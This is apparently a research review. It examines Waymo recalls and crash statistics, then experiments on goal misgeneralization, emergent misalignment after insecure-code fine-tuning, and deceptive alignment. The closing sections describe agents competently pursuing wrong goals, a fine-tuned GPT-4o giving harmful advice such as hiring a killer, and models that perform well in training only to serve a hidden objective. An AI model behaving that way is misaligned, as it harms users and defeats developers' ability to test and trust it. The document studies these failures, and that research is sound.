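Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. Baron reports that Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo engineering director, acknowledged at the launch that construction and police activity can be different on freeways.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 failures in the following April and May. Six cars in Phoenix failed to recognize signs closing a ramp and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The report attributes the Bay Area failures to software that put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, did not recognize the zone, or both. Some of those cars may therefore have recognized the zone and entered it to avoid something else, which would be a decision error, whereas the Phoenix cars evidently failed to understand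 the signs.

Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it improved the software, and began to let them return on 25 June. The failures recurred in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, based on the new recall documents, and three more on 9 November. In one incident, three cars entered a construction zone near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In another, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

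California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then stopped its freeway service elsewhere, and on 19 November it filed a recall over how its cars behave around closed lanes, but did not yet have a remedy. Nobody reported a collision or injury from these incidents.

In SAE's example of a system that fails inside its ODD, a car meets unannounced roadworks. The Phoenix zones, however, were planned in advance, and their details could have been on the cars' maps. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* argues that such zones are a daily feature of American freeways. Each zone has its own arrangement of cones, signs and lights, so a car can still meet a layout unlike any in its training data. But construction would have been near the top of any list of freeway conditions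 to test.

### A police officer hidden by passing traffic

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, over how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarizes the crash of 8 May 2026 that led to it. A Waymo car stopped at an intersection when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo completed an update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

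The software had detected the officer and interpreted the signal correctly, but it stopped treating the order as valid when the officer was out of sight. The same kind of fault occurred in Tempe, where the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. Tests built from combinations of conditions can easily miss such faults, because "officer present" and "officer hidden" are both ordinary conditions and the danger arises when the second follows the first. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledged this limit of their method.

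### How well the cases fit the argument

All these cars were apparently inside their declared domains when they failed. This is less informative than it seems, because a car that rarely leaves its domain will have nearly all its failures there, whatever their cause. The answers to the other questions distinguish the cases better.

| Case | Step that failed | Learned or hand-written | Unfamiliar input? |
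|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in Tempe, 2018 | Classification, prediction and decision | Classifier presumably learned, several rules hand-written | Probably |
| Articulated bus, 2023 | Prediction | Not stated | Unusual view of a common vehicle |
| Towed pickup, 2023 | Prediction | Not stated | Yes |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Prediction, then decision | Not stated | No |
| School bus in Austin, January 2026 | Remote assistant's answer | Neither | No |
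| Flooded road, 2026 | Decision | Not stated | Possibly, but detected |
| Closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Recognition, decision or both | Not stated | Common situation, varying layouts |
| Hidden police officer, 2026 | Keeping to an order already understood | Not stated | No |

Only the pickup and perhaps the pedestrian are good examples of inputs that met every declared condition but differed from what the model had learned. School buses and construction zones are what ISO 21448 calls known hazardous scenarios, which Waymo could have listed and tested, and presumably did. An earlier recall of 1,212 Waymo vehicles, described in NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier*, also concerned ordinary objects.

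The familiar cases also count against relying on tests inside an envelope, but for a different reason. After the spring failures, Waymo changed how its software recognized construction zones and judged the cars ready to return to freeways. Within about three months they were entering closed lanes again. Waymo had named this condition and was paying close attention to it, yet whatever tests it had run were not a reliable guide to how the cars would handle it. This resembles the earlier finding that one correct answer is weak evidence about other pictures with the same combination of values. The evidence is not decisive, because nobody outside the company knows how many construction zones the cars handled correctly.

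The cases give little support to the weak form of the claim, that an envelope gives less assurance for learned models than for hand-written software. Testing it would require knowing whether the learned parts fail more unpredictably than the other parts, and the filings almost never identify which parts are learned. NHTSA's recall form has a field for the cause of the defect, but it is blank in the school-bus, flood and construction-zone filings. The school-bus filing gives the cause in another field, as a conflict between a rule against blocking priority vehicles and a new prediction method, but the same conflict could have occurred in a program written entirely by hand.

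Closer investigation could identify the cause in individual cases. The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash is detailed enough to separate the unstable classification from the rules that reacted to it. Manufacturers write their own recall reports, which usually give a sentence or two on what the car did wrong and describe the repair in equally general terms. For example, "Improve the recognition of freeway construction zones" could mean new training images, a new rule or better maps.

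### Repairing a failure by shrinking the envelope

Waymo responded to the flooding by tightening its ODD, as Hawkins' guidance recommends. On the day of the San Antonio incident, it used weather controls and map changes to narrow what its filing calls the "approved scope of operation", so that the cars avoided places and times with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. The company could do this within hours, while a software repair was still in development.

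How well this works depends on whether the car can tell when the excluded condition is present. A freeway is easy to exclude because it is on the map, but a flood is harder because the operator has to predict where water will collect. The restriction will cover some dry roads and miss some flooded ones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that April's tighter limits had not been enough.

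School buses move, so a company can't mark them on a map, but it can suspend service during the hours they run. According to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025), the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, more than eight hours a day that include both rush hours. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined to suspend service in school districts because it believed its software update had made the cars safe enough. Its chief safety officer told KSAT that the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. The restriction would have prevented most of the incidents during those hours whether or not the update worked, so it would have been the safer choice for the children. It would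 also have taken the cars off the road when many people wanted them, and some of those people would have travelled with human drivers, who pass school buses too.

Police officers can direct traffic at any intersection at any hour, so no reasonable restriction on where or when the vehicles drive would prevent these encounters. In this case, Waymo had to change the software.

A restriction also does not repair the fault. NHTSA treats it as temporary. In its letter on the flood recall, NHTSA noted that Waymo had not supplied a remedy and required an amended report. In the freeway case, Waymo restricted its cars, changed the software, let them back and had to restrict them again. While driverless cars stay off freeways, they collect no evidence about whether the next correction works. Waymo told CBS News that it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. These tests provide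 some evidence, but if a specialist takes over early, they may not show what the software would have done next.

Developers can still exclude only conditions they have noticed. Before December 2023, nobody would have excluded trucks towed backwards. Shrinking the envelope after each failure prevents known problems from recurring as long as the restrictions hold, but it gives little protection against the next unfamiliar scene.

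### Rates and harmless failures

Case reports cannot show how often a failure happens. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, but its own analysis of federal data found that the crash rate per million miles was falling. Someone who read only the accident reports might conclude that the cars were getting worse.

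Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, so the 12 school-bus citations, issued over about seven weeks, come to roughly one per 1.2 million miles. That rate may mislead, because a car can only make this error when it meets a stopped school bus. For a child in Austin, the relevant rate is failures per stopped bus, but the filing doesn't give the number of buses for which the cars waited correctly. A collection of failures, like the misclassified photographs gathered by Hendrycks and colleagues, therefore cannot supply the terms of Pai's formula.

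The record also depends on who or what was watching the vehicles. The bus in the NTSB's account had cameras on its stop arms to photograph vehicles that drive past, which is one reason there are so many reports of this fault. Waymo found the earliest known case through its own monitoring, and that case led to no citation. Other mistakes are much less likely to be discovered.

Harm is also a poor guide to whether the software failed. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA, the child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. The software may have detected the child as soon as anyone could have. Its mistake, if it made one, may have been driving too fast for a street where a child might run out. To judge that,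 NHTSA would have to compare the car with a careful driver. Conversely, a detector that misses a pedestrian waiting on the pavement does no harm if the pedestrian stays there. The error leads to no crash or citation, so nobody learns of it unless the company searches its own recordings for such errors.

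## Crash rates of driverless fleets

Researchers need a driverless fleet's mileage as well as its crash count to calculate its crash rate. Waymo publishes both, along with an estimate of how often human drivers crash on the same streets. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The 170 million miles that the press reported in May was Waymo's total through December 2025. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million through March, so the fleet now adds about 50 million miles a quarter.

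Driverless fleets use learned models inside a declared operating envelope, so their low crash rate over many miles is the best available evidence against the strong form of the claim, that tests inside an envelope only appear to cover it.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

The table compares the number of crashes Waymo's cars had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for uncertainty in the human figure.

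| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.18 (0.15–0.21) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.18 (0.15–0.23) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.05 (0.01–0.15) |

A rate ratio of 0.18 means that Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer such crashes per mile. Collisions between vehicles at intersections account for nearly half of the reduction in injury crashes, with 15 instead of an expected 404. Waymo had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with an expected 93, and nine that injured a cyclist, compared with 65. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, at 48 per cent. Waymo had 88 of these, almost half of its total, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

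Waymo's researchers had published similar results in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles to January 2025. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections (confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent), and no type of crash was significantly more common.

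### Matching human drivers to the same streets

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers starts from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Crash rates vary within a county, so Waymo divides the map into small cells and gives more weight to the cells where its cars drive most.

Many people do not report minor crashes, whereas Waymo must report even slight ones to NHTSA. Waymo therefore assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes involving human drivers are not reported to the police, which raises its estimate of the human crash rate by about 47 per cent. It makes no such correction for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, where underreporting is probably smaller.

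The comparison must also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A driverless car that also crashes once per 100 miles has the same rate as they do, but it would seem to crash twice as often if compared with the figure of one crash in 200 miles.

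The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. People crash more often per mile late at night, so a taxi fleet that does much of its driving then would look worse than it should. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it compares Waymo with the traffic its cars join but not with sober, attentive drivers, for whom nobody has good mileage figures.

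### Independent analyses

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. It addresses the reporting problem by removing the driverless crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported, and it leaves the human figures unchanged. The researchers reduced 1,692 federal reports from 2021 to 2024 to 977 separate incidents, and then to 736 real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. For each crash, they judged from the company's description whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of sensors and the company name on the door. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159.

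Driverless Waymo cars were involved in 64 of those crashes over about 50 million miles. Human drivers covered 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways.

| Crash | Waymo crashes | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All that a person would report | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Side or angled impact | 23 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
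| Waymo car runs into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another vehicle runs into the back of a Waymo car | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The overall reduction is 68 per cent. The cyclist figure is too uncertain to show anything, because it comes from three crashes.

Both comparisons favour Waymo, but they use different crash rates for human drivers. For Phoenix, Teoh and colleagues found 1.33 human injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes raises this to 1.96, almost exactly Waymo's own benchmark of 1.95. For San Francisco, the same calculation gives 1.87, but Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Teoh and colleagues used a wide urban area that includes Oakland, while Waymo's figure concentrates on the dense streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's choice is reasonable, since those streets are probably more dangerous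 per mile, but it strongly affects the size of the advantage. Against the wider area's rate, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be 64 per cent instead of 90.

Empty cars also lower the injury figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint on automated driving systems (ADS), covers 167 driverless crashes. Somebody was hurt in 13.8 per cent of the crashes in which the driverless car was empty and 43.8 per cent of those in which it had passengers, against 65.6 per cent of comparable human crashes. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap between driverless and human crashes. Having nobody on board prevents injuries, but it doesn't show that the software drives better. Waymo responds that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by the same 82 per cent as injury crashes.

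Both independent studies still rely on company data, since the miles come from Waymo and the companies write the crash reports. Jang used a language model to classify the written descriptions, and checked the results against the field in which companies record the point of contact. That field showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one in 26 crashes, but the language model classified only seven of them that way, apparently because it relied on the company's account of events. Insurance claims avoid this problem because other people file them. Waymo cites a study of claims over 25 million miles, which the insurer Swiss Re carried out with the company. It found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injury than among human drivers.

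### Other fleets

Waymo is the only American operator that publishes its driverless miles, so outsiders cannot calculate the others' crash rates, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). For Cruise, Teoh and colleagues counted 50 crashes that a person would report. They counted ten for Zoox (Amazon's robotaxi company) and ten for all others, including those with a supervising driver. These counts mean little without the miles, and much of the mileage is missing. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) puts Waymo's share at about 49 per cent of the automated miles that AVIA, an industry association, had counted by May 2025.

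Cruise is the most useful comparison because it ran driverless cars inside a declared operating envelope in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared both companies with human ride-hail drivers there. Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than the human drivers. Cruise's driverless service did not differ dramatically from the human drivers in crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and the company stopped driverless operations. NHTSA later found that Cruise had not reported the crash fully. Declaring an envelope is therefore not enough to produce a record like Waymo's, and much of the difference must come from what each company does inside its envelope.

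Jang compared the mix of crash types, which made it possible to include every operator without knowing their miles. In rear-end crashes above a severity threshold, human drivers strike the vehicle ahead as often as they are struck from behind. Driverless cars struck the vehicle ahead 0.12 times for each time they were struck from behind. Without the dominant operator the ratio was 0.14, with an interval from 0 to 0.45, so the pattern probably holds for other companies' cars too. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path were also a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The mix of crash types doesn't give a crash rate, however, so a fleet could have a smaller share of one type and still have more crashes of every type per mile.

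### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are so rare that even hundreds of millions of miles may contain few or none. If fatal crashes happen at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is

e^(−r × n)

This falls to 5 per cent when r × n is about 3. After n miles without a fatal crash, one can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that

r < 3 / n

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used this reasoning to estimate how far a driverless fleet would have to travel without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. At a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance is 275 million miles. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, it would be 250 million.

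Waymo's fleet must have passed 275 million miles in July 2026, but its record can't be compared directly with the national death rate. That rate includes freeways and counts people who died, whereas the fleet drives on city streets and its record counts crashes that one of its cars was in. Teoh and colleagues provide a better benchmark. On surface streets in Waymo's cities, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. Against that rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough to show that the fleet has a lower rate of fatal crashes.

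The rule also requires that there were no fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues found none for Waymo up to the end of 2024. But human drivers would have had only about 1.1 over those 50 million miles, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of having none. Waymo does not publish fatal crashes separately for the longer record, because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result. It reports three crashes that caused serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, unless Waymo is still waiting for the police report on another.

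Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. The table gives the result for each possible number of fatal crashes among Waymo's three.

| Fatal crashes | 95% upper bound on the number to expect over the same distance | As a share of the human figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 79% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 105% |
| 3 | 7.8 | 130% |

If Waymo's count of fatal crashes is zero or one, its fatal crash rate is below the human rate at the usual level of confidence. If the count is two or three, the best estimate is still a third or half of the human rate, but chance could explain the difference. Waymo has shown a large reduction in serious injuries. It has probably reduced deaths too, though the published figures do not yet prove that it has.

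### Who or what deserves the credit

If the strong form of the claim were true, good results inside an envelope would be a poor guide to later results. An older calculation on Waymo's website allows a rough test. It uses 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. If Waymo has counted the same way since, its cars had another 46 in the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. In that case, the early record overstated the later risk, even though the fleet had entered new areas. Injury rates also vary little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The camera-trap classifiers, by contrast, did much worse at new locations.

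Automatic emergency braking explains only a small part of the difference in crash rates between Waymo's cars and human drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' argument that comparing cars full of expensive sensors with an average human fleet, with its old cars and distracted drivers, mainly demonstrates the effect of such braking. By Waymo's figures, emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which the equipped car hits the vehicle ahead. Those are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would prevent roughly one crash in eight. In the insurance study, comparing Waymo's cars with cars from model years 2018 to 2021 barely changed the result. Waymo's cars still had 86 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 90 per cent fewer for injury.

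The effects of other forms of help are harder to separate from those of the learned models. Quartz (2026) mentions analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The cars also carry several kinds of sensor, so that one can detect what another misses, and hand-written checks probably limit what the learned parts can make the car do. Waymo says that remote assistance is part of the reason it could expand safely. But asking an assistant usually takes too long to prevent a collision at an intersection, and a map doesn't show who is stepping onto a crosswalk. The low number of injured pedestrians therefore suggests that the learned detectors work on people who were not in the training data, although careful speeds must have helped too.

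This counts against the strong form, but it is evidence about a whole system and the company that maintains it. Waymo has changed its software over time, and its totals pool all versions. At nearly 4 million miles a week, the fleet needs less than four weeks without a serious crash to show that a new release's serious-crash rate is no worse than that of human drivers. For fatal crashes, it would need about eight months without one, and the company will usually have replaced the release by then. A software update introduced the fault that sent cars past stopped school buses, when the fleet already had a long and good record.

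Waymo's service area also keeps changing. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo operates in 15 American cities, while the crash comparison covers five areas. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles to be compared. David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but told IIHS readers that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

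Finally, the 3/n rule treats miles as independent trials, but the miles driven by a fleet of identical cars are not quite independent. When two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup within minutes, the second collision was not independent of the first. If a flood or a new kind of roadworks confused hundreds of cars on one day, that could not have been predicted from years of ordinary driving.

### The rate of harm and the rate of novelty

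A defender of the strong form can reply that crash statistics measure harm and not novelty. The distinction is sound. In the notation of Pai's formula for the probability of failure, the rate of harm is

Σ P(x) × e(x) × h(x)

where the added factor h(x) is the chance that an error on input x hurts somebody. The sum can be small because novel inputs are rare, because the software handles them well, or because its errors seldom matter. A car that stops in confusion in front of an unfamiliar obstacle may block the street without injuring anyone. Koopman, whom Infobae cites, complains for this reason that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down edge cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

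The total crash record is evidence about crashes caused by novel inputs, because these are a subset of all crashes and any upper limit on the total applies to them too. Three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate of at most one per 35 million miles, whatever the cause. If inputs that met every declared condition but that the software mishandled were a major source of serious harm on these streets, the total would be higher.

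Crash predictions have to account for both how often novel inputs occur and how much harm errors do, because both can change. If, as a worst case, novel inputs caused all of Waymo's injury crashes, at 0.67 per million miles, and each remained as dangerous as before, they would have to become 5.6 times as common for the fleet to reach the human benchmark of 3.77. That margin is comfortable for gradual growth into similar cities, but it does not cover places where novel inputs are many times more common or the same error does more damage. Freeways could be such a place, because a car that misunderstands a closed lane there is moving much faster. Waymo's 271.3 million miles contain almost no evidence about how often that would injure somebody.

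## Experiments on goals that generalize wrongly

Low crash rates on city streets are evidence about software with a narrow job, but some researchers worry about AI agents capable enough to pursue a goal over a long period. They argue that, just as a bird classifier can learn the background instead of the bird, an agent could learn a goal that merely accompanied the intended one in training, and pursue it skilfully when the two no longer coincide. The main evidence comes from small games and, more recently, language models.

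### A coin that was always in the same place

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game with computer-generated levels. A character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and only the coin earns a reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The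 reward matched the intended goal, since the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025).

The test score alone could have made the failure look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a rerun of the experiment in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin 59.13 per cent of the time. A baseline agent got it 55.50 per cent of the time, because a character that runs to the right often bumps into the coin on the way.

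An operating envelope of "all CoinRun levels with a reachable coin" covers both the training levels and the test levels, but the training data contained only one part of it, just as the Waterbirds pictures showed few waterbirds on land. Langosco and colleagues found that when they placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for the coin much more often. On Waterbirds, having about 5 per cent of the waterbirds on land was not enough to fix the problem, possibly because a network can memorize a few dozen pictures more easily than thousands of levels.

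The training method uses two networks, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The two networks learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases and kept going right.

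To separate a wrong goal from a breakdown, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path τ. One is that the agent was seeking some reward, and the other is that it was following a fixed rule with no aim. If the reward in the test is low, goal misgeneralization means that

p(τ | seeking some reward) > p(τ | fixed rule)

on average. In a small grid world, this calculation put the probability that an agent was seeking a reward at over 99.9 per cent when it walked to the goal's old position, and at about 7 per cent when it got stuck. Langosco and colleagues admit that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

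### Other systems that pursued the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that also covers systems trained without rewards. Under this definition, a model's goal has misgeneralized if the model is capable of the intended task in a new setting but its behaviour fits some other task. The model doesn't have to contain a representation of a goal or want anything. The table lists one case from Langosco and colleagues (the keys and chests) and three from Shah and colleagues.

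| System | In training | In the test | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game agent rewarded for opening chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |
| Game agent rewarded for apples and penalized for monster attacks | Episodes of 25 steps, with monsters almost always present | Episodes of 200 steps | Went on collecting shields after the monsters were gone |
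| Agent rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order | A guide that knew the order | A guide that visited them in a wrong order | Followed the guide and kept losing points |
| Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters | Ten worked examples in its instructions, each with two unknown quantities | Sums with no unknowns | Asked needless questions such as "What's 6?" |

More varied training fixed the monster case. Agents trained on 100-step episodes met situations without monsters and behaved correctly afterwards. The researchers designed most of these tests to produce a failure, so the cases show that wrong goals can arise but not how often. The agent that followed the guide is better evidence of how often they arise, because another team built it for a different purpose.

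That agent also shows why a competent failure can be worse than a breakdown. When Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which usually loses few points or none. When it followed the wrong guide, it made its way through a world full of obstacles and collected one penalty after another.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether agents in unfamiliar situations behave coherently at all. They trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, some for one shape and some for two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first. If an agent's choices are coherent, one score per object should predict them:

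P(A before B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Scores fitted to some pairs correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.7 per cent of the other pairs. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Nothing in the training had required consistent preferences among these objects.

The preferences also depended on the training history. Agents still preferred features of their first goal after the researchers trained them on a second. Shape usually mattered more than colour to these agents, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agents, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. So it is hard to guess in advance which feature an agent will treat as the goal. But these failures are not random, since Brown and Young could predict much of the behaviour with a simple model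 of how training changes a few hidden values.

### Language models trained on a narrow task

Game agents are trained only on their game, so researchers have also looked for unexpected generalization in large language models. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. On new programming requests, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting that a user tired of her husband hire a killer. Another language model rated 20 per cent of the further-trained GPT-4o's answers to eight such questions as misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what the developers intended. The figure was 0 for the original GPT-4o and about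 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same training.

Two controls suggest that the insecure code alone was not the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly harmful, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user explicitly asked for it, such as for teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the intent implied by the examples matters. The original examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "harm the user", so testing a model on more programming requests could not show which rule it had learned.

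Other researchers have reproduced this effect, called emergent misalignment, but not consistently. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it again in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. Only two of the open models showed it in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. They also point out that Betley's team had picked the eight questions after seeing interesting answers. On 48 questions the team had fixed beforehand, the rate was 6 per cent instead of 20.

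The training data seem to matter at least as much as the model. Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect in one of two runs when they trained Llama-3.1-70B on insecure code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training a close relative, Llama-3.3-70B, on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. The two studies used different questions and judges, so their results support only a broad contrast.

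Researchers also disagree about how easily developers could prevent the misalignment. Betley and colleagues followed one 32-billion-parameter model through training and concluded that stopping early would probably not help. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training and found that the models had learned, on average, 93 per cent of the task before the misalignment appeared. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90 per cent of the skill. Their evidence is broader, but developers can stop at the right moment only if they know which bad behaviour to test for.

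Some of the apparent change may come from how researchers measure it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to minor properties of the training data. The models seemed to recover almost at once after a few good examples, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that the single rate usually reported changes substantially with the judge and doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. It calls the explanation for why narrow data generalize so broadly "contested".

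Betley and colleagues do not regard emergent misalignment as goal misgeneralization, because the harmful behaviour is diffuse and does not pursue any goal. Their results show that a model can score well on a narrow task while its behaviour changes greatly elsewhere, but they are weak evidence that a language model will competently pursue a wrong goal.

### A model that fails on the same questions under another label

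Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a small language model in which researchers can control how the failure happens. They first taught it to imitate two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. The questions under the two labels are identical. After this training, the model answered as each character about half the time.

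They then rewarded correct answers only on questions labelled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent, and accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40 per cent to zero. The model now answered as Alice almost every time.

A simplified calculation explains the result. If w₁ is the share of answers given as Alice, w₂ the share given as Bob, and r₁ and r₂ their average rewards in training, then training raises

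w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂

by shifting weight to the character with the higher reward. On questions labelled A, r₂ is zero, so Bob disappears. No term in the formula depends on what either character does with questions labelled B.

In another version, each question included a year from 2024 to 2027. After training on 2025 questions, the model improved on that year but still did poorly on 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 questions fixed that year but not 2027. A developer who repaired each year's failures only after they appeared would still face new failures the next year. Barzdukas and colleagues planted these patterns and do not expect natural failures to look much like them. The models show only that such failures are possible, and researchers can use them to test methods.

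### Why more of the same tests do not help

The argument that perception failures bear on goals is that wrong goals have the same source as shortcuts, since held-out tests cannot separate rules that all fit the training data. Bayes' rule makes this exact. For the CoinRun agent,

odds after testing = odds before testing × P(results | seeks the coin) / P(results | runs right)

If the coin is always at the right-hand end, an agent that seeks the coin and one that runs right score the same, so even a million tests do not change the odds that an agent is seeking the coin. If the coin is moved, and a coin-seeking agent gets it in 95 per cent of levels while one that runs right gets it by accident in 55 per cent, then ten successes in ten levels multiply those odds by more than 200. A few tests that separate the candidate rules are more informative than any number that do not, but somebody has to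 think of the second rule first, as with Waterbirds and the chest X-rays.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) apply this reasoning to advanced AI in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They consider models that search for ways to achieve an objective, which may not be the one their developers trained for. They worry most about what they call deceptive alignment, in which a model does well in training only as a means to its own objective.

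Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, explain why the usual remedies might not help. They consider an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world responds to actions and a learned model of which outcomes are good. More training data might improve the first model and make the agent less clumsy in new situations. But if the second model is biased, the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong outcome, whereas improving a detector usually just reduces its errors.

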